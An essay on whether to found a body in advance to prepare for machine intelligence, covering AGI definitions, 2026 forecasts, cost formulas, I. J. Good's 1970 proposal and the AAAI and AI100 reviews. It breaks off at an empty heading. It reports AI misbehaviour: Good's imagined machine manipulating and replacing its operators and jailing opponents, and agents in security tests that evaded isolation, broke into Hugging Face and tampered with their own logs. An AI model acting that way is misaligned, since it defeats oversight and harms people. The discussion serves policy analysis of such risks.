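# Whether to set up a body in advance to prepare for machine intelligence

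## Machine intelligence, its expected arrival and the kinds of preparatory body

Machine intelligence refers to AI systems that match or exceed people across most intellectual work. A preparatory body is a committee, panel, institute or agency set up to prepare for such systems before they arrive. The statistician I. J. Good proposed one in 1970, and governments, universities and researchers have proposed or founded others since. Whether to set one up depends partly on what it would do and partly on how much time remains.

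In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, brought about 80 people to the US Capitol. They were officials, national security specialists, academics, company staff and members of civil society groups, and a preparatory body might have a similar membership. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises the discussion and lists policy options, most of which would involve desk and laboratory work. Some staff would test new AI models to find out how long they can pursue a research problem without help. Others would review incident reports from AI companies, or write wargames in which terrorists misuse an AI system or its operators lose control of it. Staff would also compare the latest results with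 "signposts", capabilities that officials had agreed beforehand to treat as warnings, and send the comparison to the departments concerned.

Without such a body, the tests, reports and plans may be spread across separate offices, and some may not exist. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the US government had invested heavily in AI but had no robust contingency plans for future systems that bring wider risks. Participants in the meeting called the government's existing efforts fragmented.

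### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system about as capable as a person across the full range of intellectual tasks, but no more precise definition is generally accepted. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, describes AGI in its Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". As Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains, a system meets this definition only if it can do many kinds of work without a person directing every action.

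Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, sets a higher bar. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes remarks from January 2026 in which he required a system to exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can", including the ability to produce a new theory of physics or a new genre of art, as well as physical skill like that of athletes. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes his proposed "Einstein Test", which checks whether a system given only the knowledge available up to 1911 can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

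Suppose a system can work unsupervised for weeks at a time and does the work of accountants, programmers and paralegals better than they do, but has never had an original scientific idea and cannot control a robot. If jobs like these make up most of the economy's valuable work, the system is AGI under OpenAI's Charter but falls far short of Hassabis's definition. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed "the AGI era" at the model's launch in September 2026. People who agreed on everything the model could do could still disagree with him, because they could define AGI differently.

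Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than any person in nearly all intellectual work. Since September 2026 the US government has also officially used the word for AI in general, so the word does not reliably indicate how capable a system is.

### Forecasts of arrival

Forecasts made in 2026 range from "about now" to the second half of the century. The broadest survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, covers AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The AI Futures Project, a small group that models AI progress, revises its forecasts every few months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives its April figures. The website Metaculus combines its users' forecasts. Hassabis gave his newest estimate to a magazine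 in October, as reported in Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

| Forecaster and date | What has to exist | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | AGI: better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| The same survey, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
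| Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026 | Automated Coder: an AI company would sooner lose all its software engineers than its AI | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| Metaculus, 26 October 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, 26 October 2026 | First general AI system | November 2030 |
| Hassabis, October 2026, in Tom's Guide | AGI in his own strict sense | 2028 or 2029 |

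The experts' median year of 2050 assumes that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which they gave an 80% chance. On the same condition, they gave a 25% chance of AGI before 2039 and a 25% chance of it after 2065. Multiplying by the 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so AGI becomes more likely than not some way after 2050. The definition is also demanding on price, since the system has to be on the market and cost no more than five times the human labour it replaces.

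One early check suggests that the panel underestimates the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts of the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The record was an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April, and each group's median forecast was between three and four hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. However, this result covers only software, and the panel's definition of AGI includes every desk profession.

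An Automated Coder is a much narrower thing than AGI. The AI Futures Project's nearest equivalent to AGI is "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and in April its forecasters moved their medians for that about a year and a half nearer as well. On 16 August the AI Futures Project published a further update with a simple way to estimate the coding date. Let *u* be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. If *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months, the time left is

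*t* = *d* × log₂[(*u* at Automated Coder − 1) / (*u* today − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs were a speed-up of 2 today, a speed-up of 20 at the milestone and a doubling time of five months. With these inputs, reaching the milestone takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028. But the measurement of today's speed-up is disputed, and he treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound. Using 1.04 instead of 2 delays the milestone by two years, to spring 2030.

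The group's full model has more components, and its members adjust the output using their own judgement. Brendan Halstead, for instance, lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. Kokotajlo also compared events with *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario of rapid progress, and found that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace. All the August dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would push them back.

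Metaculus forecasts depend a good deal on how the question defines general AI. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the Metaculus question, includes among its criteria a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose the machine through text, images and audio. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the full definition is too strict, because it also requires robotics, and too loose, because a system could meet it without being able to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas. It adds that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. The site's forecasts also fit together poorly. Its users expect weakly general AI in September 2027 and superintelligence about 28 months later, which would be January 2030, ten months before they expect the first general AI system. Medians cannot strictly be added in this way, and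 only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, against some 1,900 for the other, but the mismatch is still a reason not to treat any of these dates as accurate to the month.

The heads of AI laboratories spoke of much nearer dates in September 2026, mostly without defining what would arrive. Brockman said that people looking back in a couple of years would probably place the creation of AGI at "about this time", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought that slowing down might provide "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry had to "pace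 the frontier", as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported, but that statement gives no date.

Differences in definition do not seem to explain the whole spread of dates, because Hassabis sets the highest bar of all and yet his date comes some twenty years before the expert panel's median. His estimate also moved quickly, from five to ten years away in January to around 2030 in May and 2028 or 2029 by October. According to Tom's Guide, he acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously, so his public dates may not be pure forecasts. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, agrees with Hassabis's January estimate and expects no AGI this decade.

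Evidence from November suggests faster progress but does little to narrow the range of expected arrival dates. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI was surpassing people "in domain after domain". *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) reported one group's claim that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. As of 24 November, the AI Futures Project's latest forecast was from August.

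### Lead time and triggers

Lead time is the time between the decision to create a body and the day it can do its job. During that time the body needs a charter or a law, a budget, staff and, for some kinds of work, access to the AI systems themselves. Amodei has compared political institutions facing AI to Tolkien's Treebeard because they respond so slowly. With a lead time of three years, a body approved in December 2026 would be ready at the end of 2029. That is about twenty years before the expert panel's median date, less than a year before Metaculus's date for the first general AI system, and possibly after Hassabis's date. If Brockman is right, it is already too late to have the body ready in time.

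The forecasts can also change while the founders are setting up the body. Anthony (2020) asked Metaculus's users *When will the first general AI system be devised*, and at the end of October 2025 their median answer was June 2033. Over the next year, that date moved two and a half years earlier, a shift almost as long as the lead time in the example. Forecasts can also move later. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier in 2026.

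Planners can avoid some of this by tying action to a trigger, an event or measurement agreed beforehand, instead of a year. The signposts in the Federation of American Scientists report, such as an AI system's ability to automate research and development or to operate on its own over long periods, could serve as triggers. Companies already use triggers. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires additional safeguards once models reach specified thresholds of capability and risk.

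A trigger works only if the people bound by it can tell when it has been met. An agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft once used AGI as a trigger, but *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) points out that even those two companies could not agree on what the term meant. It also quotes Brockman's later description of AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which nobody can measure. A task length or a test score is easier to check but may measure the wrong thing.

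### Kinds of body by function

The simplest preparatory body is a one-off study panel. The US Congress created one, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, in 2018. Its 15 members delivered their final report in March 2021, and the commission closed that October. A panel like this can recruit busy people because the work is part-time and temporary. However, it cannot follow what happens after its report or make anyone adopt its recommendations.

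A standing scientific assessment reports repeatedly over time. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has reviewed published research since 1988 and gives governments a common account of the evidence, even when they disagree about policy. It does no original research and cannot order a government to do anything. Its full assessments take years to complete, which would be awkward for machine intelligence, since some of the forecasts above are measured in months.

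Coordinating departments within a government requires a different kind of body, a committee or centre whose members can see what each department knows. The US National Counterterrorism Center brings together intelligence on terrorism from across the government and plans joint responses, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests an AI risk hub modelled in part on it. Such a hub can discover when two agencies each have part of the information needed to recognise a threat. It cannot direct the agencies' operations, just as US law bars the counterterrorism centre's director from doing so. It also has no authority outside government, including over the private companies that build the most capable AI systems.

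Research institutes produce the methods and specialists that the other bodies use. One such institute is METR, the non-profit that produced the task-length measurements. Amodei names it as the kind of outside evaluator that AI companies should give employee-like access, to check safety practices and report incidents. But an institute needs a company's invitation to get that access, and if it finds something alarming, it can publish or warn but cannot stop a release.

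An agency with legal powers can enforce rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, inspects them, fines their operators and can order a shutdown. Its authority is limited to what its statute grants. An AI agency of this type would also need a legislature to grant its powers, so it would probably have the longest lead time of the five kinds of body. In November, Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced development. A company can adopt several of these voluntarily, but binding its competitors requires a law and someone to enforce it.

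Whatever their function, these bodies also differ in whether they are advisory and whether they are standing. An advisory body, such as the national security commission or the climate panel, can study and recommend but cannot compel anyone. A standing body has no fixed end date. The climate panel is a standing body and continues to operate, while the commission closed under a sunset clause, a provision that ends a body or a law on a stated date. The choice of that date for a preparatory body again depends on the forecasts. Under Hassabis's estimate, a body that closed in 2032 would have several years to work after AGI arrived, but under the expert panel's estimate it would probably close before then.

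## I. J. Good's 1970 proposal and the argument for starting early

I. J. Good was a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on code-breaking during the Second World War. His paper *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) appeared in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*. In it, he sorted computers into thirteen generations, the last five of which did not yet exist, and expected an "ultra-intelligent machine" within a few decades. He suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers.

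lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on AI dangers, quotes the passage in which Good made the proposal. Even if the chance of such a machine arriving soon was small, he wrote, "the repercussions would be so enormous, good or bad" that it was not too early to consider it. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and the safeguards by 1980. The association in this passage is one "for considering it", a more modest job than dealing with the dangers, and closer to an advisory body than to a regulator.

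Whether the 1980 deadline seemed early enough depended on the forecast. Good, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had guessed in 1962 that the machine would come in 1978, which would have made the discussion two years late. By 1970 he had moved his estimate further off, but others expected quick results. Darrach (1970), in a magazine article, quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years", and one at genius level a few months after that. Neither Good's 1962 guess nor Minsky's prediction came true.

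### The intelligence explosion

Good expected enormous repercussions because he thought machines would improve themselves. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", roughly what people now call superintelligence. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one than people could. That machine could then design an even better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

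His 1962 essay describes a route to this point. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times as much to build one with the latent intelligence of a baby. For a little more money, they would build a "baby Newton". They would educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Good accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but he thought it "odds on" that it did not.

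The 1966 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. It also attaches a condition, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. According to Gizmodo, discussions of AI rarely leave out Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, but the article's quotation of that argument omits the condition, which comes next. The opening and the condition help explain why Good wanted an association rather than a ban, since he hoped for the machine but doubted that it would be safe by default.

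In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to companies that already use AI to write most of their code. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. AI systems add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, which add to it further. This loop runs faster through software than through hardware, because better software can go back into research almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

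Several things could slow the loop down. Good ideas become harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more. In a simple model, the effect of harder ideas depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If *r* is 1.5, doubling the effort makes software about 2.8 times as efficient, so the same chips can run about 2.8 times as many AI researchers, and the next doubling takes less time than the last. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

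Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. They calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if AI did all the research, *r* stayed at that level and nothing else held the work back. The estimates rest on limited data, and the evidence on whether a shortage of computing power would stop the process is mixed. They judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would start an explosion, but that the newest systems are probably getting close. The AI Futures Project is more definite. The title of its November update, listed in the references of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), puts the explosion in 2027.

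### Why Good did not rely on the off switch

Some people had suggested standing ready to cut the machine's power. In the passage lukeprog quotes from the 1970 paper, Good thought this would fail because the machine would be giving advice, which could include advice on who should operate it. It could recommend paying its operators well and select older men who did not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people would have to watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

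The story illustrates that a switch protects people only while whoever controls it is willing and able to use it. It does not prove that every advanced machine could defeat a switch, because it assumes that people give the machine a say in appointments. Systems much weaker than the machine in the story have already bypassed other barriers. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their own activity.

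### What became of the proposal

Nobody seems to have founded the association. The timeline by lukeprog runs to 1993, and its entries after 1970 are a novel and the work of individual writers. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1988 that humanity might have to hurry towards intelligent machines to survive other dangers. The timeline is an incomplete list of ideas, so the fact that it doesn't mention an association is only weak evidence that none was founded. But the 1970 paper attracted attention mainly for what it revealed about Good's wartime work, and apparently no article cited its discussion of ultraintelligent machines until 2012.

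Individuals later returned to the subject. *Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines* (1991), an article in the newsletter of the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association, is about how people could control a machine significantly more intelligent than any human. Good had hoped that the safeguards would be thoroughly discussed by 1980, eleven years before the article appeared.

### When an early start is worth the cost

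In his passage, Good claims that the machine might come soon and that its effects would be enormous. These claims support setting up an association only if preparation would improve the outcome and would take too long to leave until the machine is clearly close. If so, deciding when to start means comparing the cost with the expected benefit.

Let *L* be the lead time in years. In the earlier example *L* was 3 and the body was ready at the end of 2029, whereas founders who waited a year would have one at the end of 2030. Waiting saves one year's cost, *c*. It makes a difference to readiness only if machine intelligence arrives during 2030, because before then neither body would be ready and afterwards both would be. Let *h* be the probability of arrival in that one year, and *B* the value, in money, of being ready when it happens. Starting now is worth it if

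*h* × *B* > *c*

If the body costs $10 million a year and *h* is 1%, *B* must exceed $1 billion. A higher probability lowers the required *B*. The expert panel's forecast of roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 averages about 1.6% a year, which would require a *B* of about $630 million. Metaculus's median date of November 2030 for the first general AI system implies an average of about 12% a year, which would require about $80 million. These averages are crude, since neither group spreads its probability evenly across years, but they show that 1% is not unreasonably high.

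A billion dollars is also small compared with what might be at stake. If a badly handled arrival would do $10 trillion of damage, a body that lowers the probability of that damage by one in ten thousand is worth $1 billion. It might do this if it had a one-in-ten chance of working out a useful safeguard in time, a company or government had a one-in-ten chance of adopting the safeguard, and adoption cut the risk of disaster by one percentage point. Changing any of these guesses by a factor of ten changes the estimated benefit by the same factor. If nobody with power would listen, *B* is zero and the expense is not justified, however likely the arrival is.

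So the case for starting early depends mostly on how much a body would improve the outcome beyond what companies, universities and existing agencies would achieve without it. Nobody has measured that for a preparatory body, and the size of the danger does not show how much a body would help. Two people could agree on when machine intelligence will arrive and how much damage it would do, and still disagree about founding the body because one of them thinks its reports would go unread.

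The formula also assumes the founders get no useful warning. If they could count on more than *L* years' notice, they could save their money until the notice came. An intelligence explosion makes such notice less likely, since the most capable systems could appear only months after systems that looked manageable. Chan and colleagues add that AI companies use new systems internally first, which means much of the acceleration could happen before outsiders saw it.

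### Would it justify preparing for anything?

This kind of reasoning can seem to justify funding a body to prepare for any catastrophe that someone imagines to be large enough. If an alien invasion had a one-in-a-million chance of happening in a particular year, and being ready for it were worth $100 trillion, *h* × *B* would be $100 million, ten times the cost of a $10 million body.

The error in the calculation is in *B*, which is the value of being ready, not the size of the catastrophe. Nobody can say how a staff of forty would improve the outcome of an alien invasion, but to prepare for machine intelligence they could test existing models and draw up emergency plans. The estimate of *h* also needs evidence, and here the objection has some merit, because the forecasts of the 1960s and 1970s were badly wrong. At the Federation of American Scientists' meeting in September 2025, one view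 was still that AGI was too incoherent an idea, or too distant, to deserve policymakers' sustained attention.

A body founded in 1970 with a budget of $10 million a year in today's money would have cost $560 million over 56 years, and the event it was preparing for would still not have happened. But Good asked for an association, and a group of academics who met once a year might cost $50,000 a year. Even with *h* at 0.1%, readiness would have to be worth only $50 million to justify that cost. The objection is a good reason not to have built a large agency in 1970, but it is a weak argument against the small association Good proposed.

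### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described a difficulty with all early planning in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change its course easily but do not know what effects it will have. By the time they know, so many companies and users depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, suggests that the staff of a preparatory body will not know what to plan for at first and will be unable to carry out their plans once they do.

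Good's 1962 essay shows how early plans can go wrong. He wanted there eventually to be only one "oracle", controlled by the United Nations, because separate machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he supposed they would hold a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and decide to merge. A body planning on this basis would have prepared for international custody of a single machine, but in 2026 competing private companies build the leading systems and run many copies of them at once.

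His warning about the operators has held up much better, because it did not depend on how the machine worked. An early body might therefore do better to study who will control the machines, who will check on them and who can stop them than to write technical rules for a particular design. Another way round the dilemma, proposed by Chan and colleagues, is to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. For instance, a government could arrange with data centre operators a way to pause particular AI research, but use it only if agreed indicators showed a dangerous acceleration.

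A body can start collecting those indicators early. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of research contributions that AI produces and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient. Companies hold most of the figures, and current reporting laws either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify what to report. The dilemma was more serious in 1970, when there was no advanced system to examine. Planners in 2026 can at least study the systems that may build the next ones, though those could still surprise them.

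### Bad rules and alarm

A body can also do harm, in which case *B* is negative and a higher chance of arrival weakens the case for founding it. Chan and colleagues, who favour strong preparations, note that a government could use poorly drafted powers to slow research at every company except its favourite. The Federation of American Scientists notes that restricting access to advanced models may prevent misuse but also stifle useful innovation and safety research. Some measures that would be essential if AGI were close could be unnecessary or counterproductive if AI develops gradually.

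Mistakes made early can last. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out that the internet is still shaped by early decisions, such as its technical protocols and Section 230, the US law that limits websites' liability for what their users post. They use this example to argue for thinking early about AI agents, but it applies equally to early rules that turn out badly.

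Another risk is that rivals might take or threaten pre-emptive action if a country seemed about to turn a modest lead in AI into a decisive military one, according to Chan and colleagues. A government body that announced an approaching intelligence explosion could encourage that belief. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' meeting were wary of this sort of escalation. They were sceptical of a "Manhattan Project for AI" and cautioned against describing competition between the US and China as a simple race to AGI.

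An association for discussion avoids much of the danger from bad rules because it cannot impose any, and it can correct a mistaken report in the next one. An agency with legal powers has more reason to wait for evidence or to work under a sunset clause. Either kind of body could cause alarm, and an advisory one has little to work with except its public statements. But if no body existed when an intelligence explosion began, governments would still want to respond at once, and officials with no experience of the subject would draft the rules in a hurry.

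### Leaving the work to later AI systems

Good himself raised the most awkward objection to starting early. In a 1982 passage that lukeprog quotes, he considered how to design an ethical machine when philosophers had failed to settle the underlying problems in 2,500 years. He could not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it. The same reasoning could apply to preparation in general. If a machine in 2030 will do a year of policy research in an afternoon, there seems little point in paying people to do that research in 2027.

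Part of the answer is in Good's 1970 paper, where the machine he feared took over by giving advice. People need some reason to trust a machine's motives before they ask it how to control machines. Chan and colleagues describe reliable oversight of AI by other AI systems as an unsolved problem, and worry that a misaligned system, one with aims its makers did not intend, could "poison" the development of its successors.

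MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for starting early even if alignment succeeds. They expect AI to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, and agree that people could leave some of the resulting problems to an aligned superintelligence. But other problems would arise before it existed, such as a group using less advanced AI to seize power. Some opportunities would also close early, because the first decisions set precedents or because one party became so powerful that it no longer had to negotiate.

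Another reason is that institutions take time to act, however good the advice they receive. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the US approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine. A key meeting took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly in part because the regulator had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. They also imagine the 20th century happening ten times as fast, to show how acceleration would affect decisions. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum, which is too little time to consult his allies even with a brilliant adviser.

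Their last reason is the "veil of ignorance", a term from political philosophy for choosing rules without knowing one's own position under them. While no one knows which country or company will lead in AI, each has a reason to agree to share power, in case it ends up behind. Once one is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to sign. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply similar thinking to resources in space, where the first to arrive could gain a lasting advantage. A superintelligence could draft a better treaty than people can today, but it could not restore the uncertainty that made the parties willing to agree.

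If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, a preparatory body should leave for later whatever a trustworthy AI system could do quickly, and spend its time on agreements, laws and institutions. They also want officials to start building and testing AI tools for decision-making and to remove needless obstacles to using them, so the body could help governments prepare to use AI in this way. This all depends heavily on AI bringing change as fast as they expect. If the same changes took fifty years, institutions could adapt gradually, with AI advice improving alongside them, and much less would need to be done in advance.

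### No-regrets actions

Some preparations are worth making no matter when AGI arrives. The Federation of American Scientists calls these "no-regrets" actions. They improve preparedness, awareness of what is happening and the capacity of institutions, without requiring confident predictions about AI. Participants in the Federation's meeting disagreed about when AGI would arrive and even about what the term meant, but they largely agreed that such steps were worthwhile.

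The formula can include them with one more term. Let *b* be the benefit that the work brings each year even if machine intelligence does not arrive. The condition becomes

*h* × *B* + *b* > *c*

If *b* is larger than *c*, the work pays for itself even when *h* is zero, and nobody has to settle the argument about dates. Suppose a $10 million testing team saves the armed forces $12 million a year by finding faults in AI software before they buy it. The team is worth having even if AGI never comes, and any help it gives in preparing for AGI is an additional benefit.

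Contingency planning is the clearest example in the Federation of American Scientists' report. Officials who rehearse their response to a terrorist group using AI to make a biological weapon also practise for an attack without AI. Secure channels for companies to report incidents, without fear of unclear or punitive responses, would be useful for the models already on sale. So would safety standards for AI in defence and closer coordination with the allied countries that supply AI hardware. Participants thought the government should be as strict with AI in defence as it is with other weapons systems.

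Few of these are strictly free of regret, because the staff could have done something else. A central coordination hub would need specialists whom the government is already slow to hire, and if AI progressed gradually, they might have been more useful in the health or energy departments. Large projects are not free of regret at all. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that a government "grand project" on AI could easily cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and spending that much makes sense only to someone with firm views about what is coming and when.

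## Two expert reviews of long-term AI, 2008 to 2016

Good had hoped that people would thoroughly discuss ultraintelligent machines by 1980. In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, began such a discussion. The AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, commissioned the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The White House published a broader review in 2016. Neither group saw much urgency or called for a new body to prepare for machine intelligence.

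### The AAAI panel

The panel had 25 members, most of them well-known AI researchers, including Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz and Sebastian Thrun. In its published charge, AAAI asked them to consider what AI might achieve and when, including the possibility that it would surpass human intelligence. AAAI also asked them to respond to fears that people could lose control of intelligent machines, and cited Good's writing on the intelligence explosion. It wanted them to discuss what people could do in advance, such as "preparatory analysis, practices, or machinery".

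The members split into three groups. David McAllester chaired the group on the pace and control of AI, Milind Tambe the group on disruptive advances and their timing, and David Waltz the group on ethics and law. After several months of discussion by email and phone, they met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Some members described the results at a conference that July, in a one-hour session listed in IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009).

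The chairs published an interim report in August. According to *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. Members suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable. The chairs gave little of that explanation themselves, and they gave no date for human-level AI, although the panel had been asked about timing.

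Panel members still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. Some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so that technical work could establish how likely one was. Members also recommended research on privacy and on machines that can explain their reasoning. One group considered who would be liable if an autonomous system did costly and unforeseen damage. Another imagined malware that used AI to learn about its victims over a long period before acting. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such attacks, but the panel favoured research on defences before any occurred.

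The August report was presented as preliminary, but no final version seems to have followed. A book on the singularity reprinted it three years later, still under the title *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012).

### The 1975 Asilomar conference

Horvitz and Selman chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in February 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Some biologists feared that an altered bacterium could escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In July 1974, a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford had publicly asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally have. The group also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of this research, to set up an advisory committee.

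NIH created the committee that October, so the call for a pause led to it more directly than the conference did. At Asilomar the scientists agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk, including secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They also agreed that some experiments were too dangerous to do with the precautions then available. The committee first met the day after the conference and worked on turning the conference's conclusions into rules. NIH issued the rules in June 1976, 23 months after Berg's group made its request, and laboratories that wanted NIH money had to follow them. The committee continued for more than four decades.

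The AI panel led to nothing similar. Horvitz and Selman point out that in 1975 biologists urgently had to deal with a new ability to modify genes, and that they met during a moratorium. AI had progressed steadily, at a pace its researchers called somewhat disappointing, and no one wanted to stop any AI experiments. AAAI also had no equivalent of NIH's grants, so it could not have made laboratories follow rules even if the panel had written them.

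Some years later, in a set of lecture slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman gave further reasons why the biologists' example was hard to follow. Their experiments posed immediate risks to researchers and the public, which physical containment greatly reduced. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but it would be much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, such as face recognition or the autonomous systems in cars and financial trading. He thought it more promising to build safeguards into AI systems, such as a separate AI module that monitors the main one.

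These differences explain why the panel did not propose a regulator, but they do not rule out a smaller standing committee. Members could have asked AAAI to repeat the review every few years, or to keep a list of results that would justify another review. Neither step would have required a moratorium or an immediate danger.

### The One Hundred Year Study on AI

Horvitz later set up a standing committee himself. He explained in a memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), that many of the panel's subjects were too large for a single study. He wanted a century-long programme and decided that a university would be its most stable host. Stanford accepted his proposal in June 2014, about five years after the Asilomar meeting.

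The programme, known as AI100, has a standing committee with rotating membership. Every five years the committee recruits a separate panel, which spends about a year assessing AI and its effects on society. The committee can order special studies in between. The programme is advisory and has a wide remit. The memo lists 18 possible topics, from neuroscience to warfare, and loss of control is only one of them. Horvitz wanted people to study loss of control even if fears about it were unwarranted, because the research could either ease those fears or suggest precautions. He also expected that delays in using useful AI would do more harm than the applications some people worried about.

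The AAAI panel and AI100 overlap considerably in membership. AI100's first report, published in September 2016, had 17 authors, five of whom had been on the AAAI panel. So had Sheila McIlraith, who according to AI100 now chairs its standing committee. Each new AI100 panel answers the same standing questions, so its answers can be compared with earlier ones. A second report appeared in 2021 and a third on 10 November 2026. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes the third as a 127-page document by a panel under Michael Wooldridge of Oxford.

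AI100's reports come five years apart, which is a long time in AI. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a little over a year after the second report, so the next full assessment came four years after ChatGPT's launch. The AI Index, an annual publication that tracks measures such as test results and investment, partly fills the gap. It began as an idea within AI100, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), and is now independent.

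### The 2016 White House report

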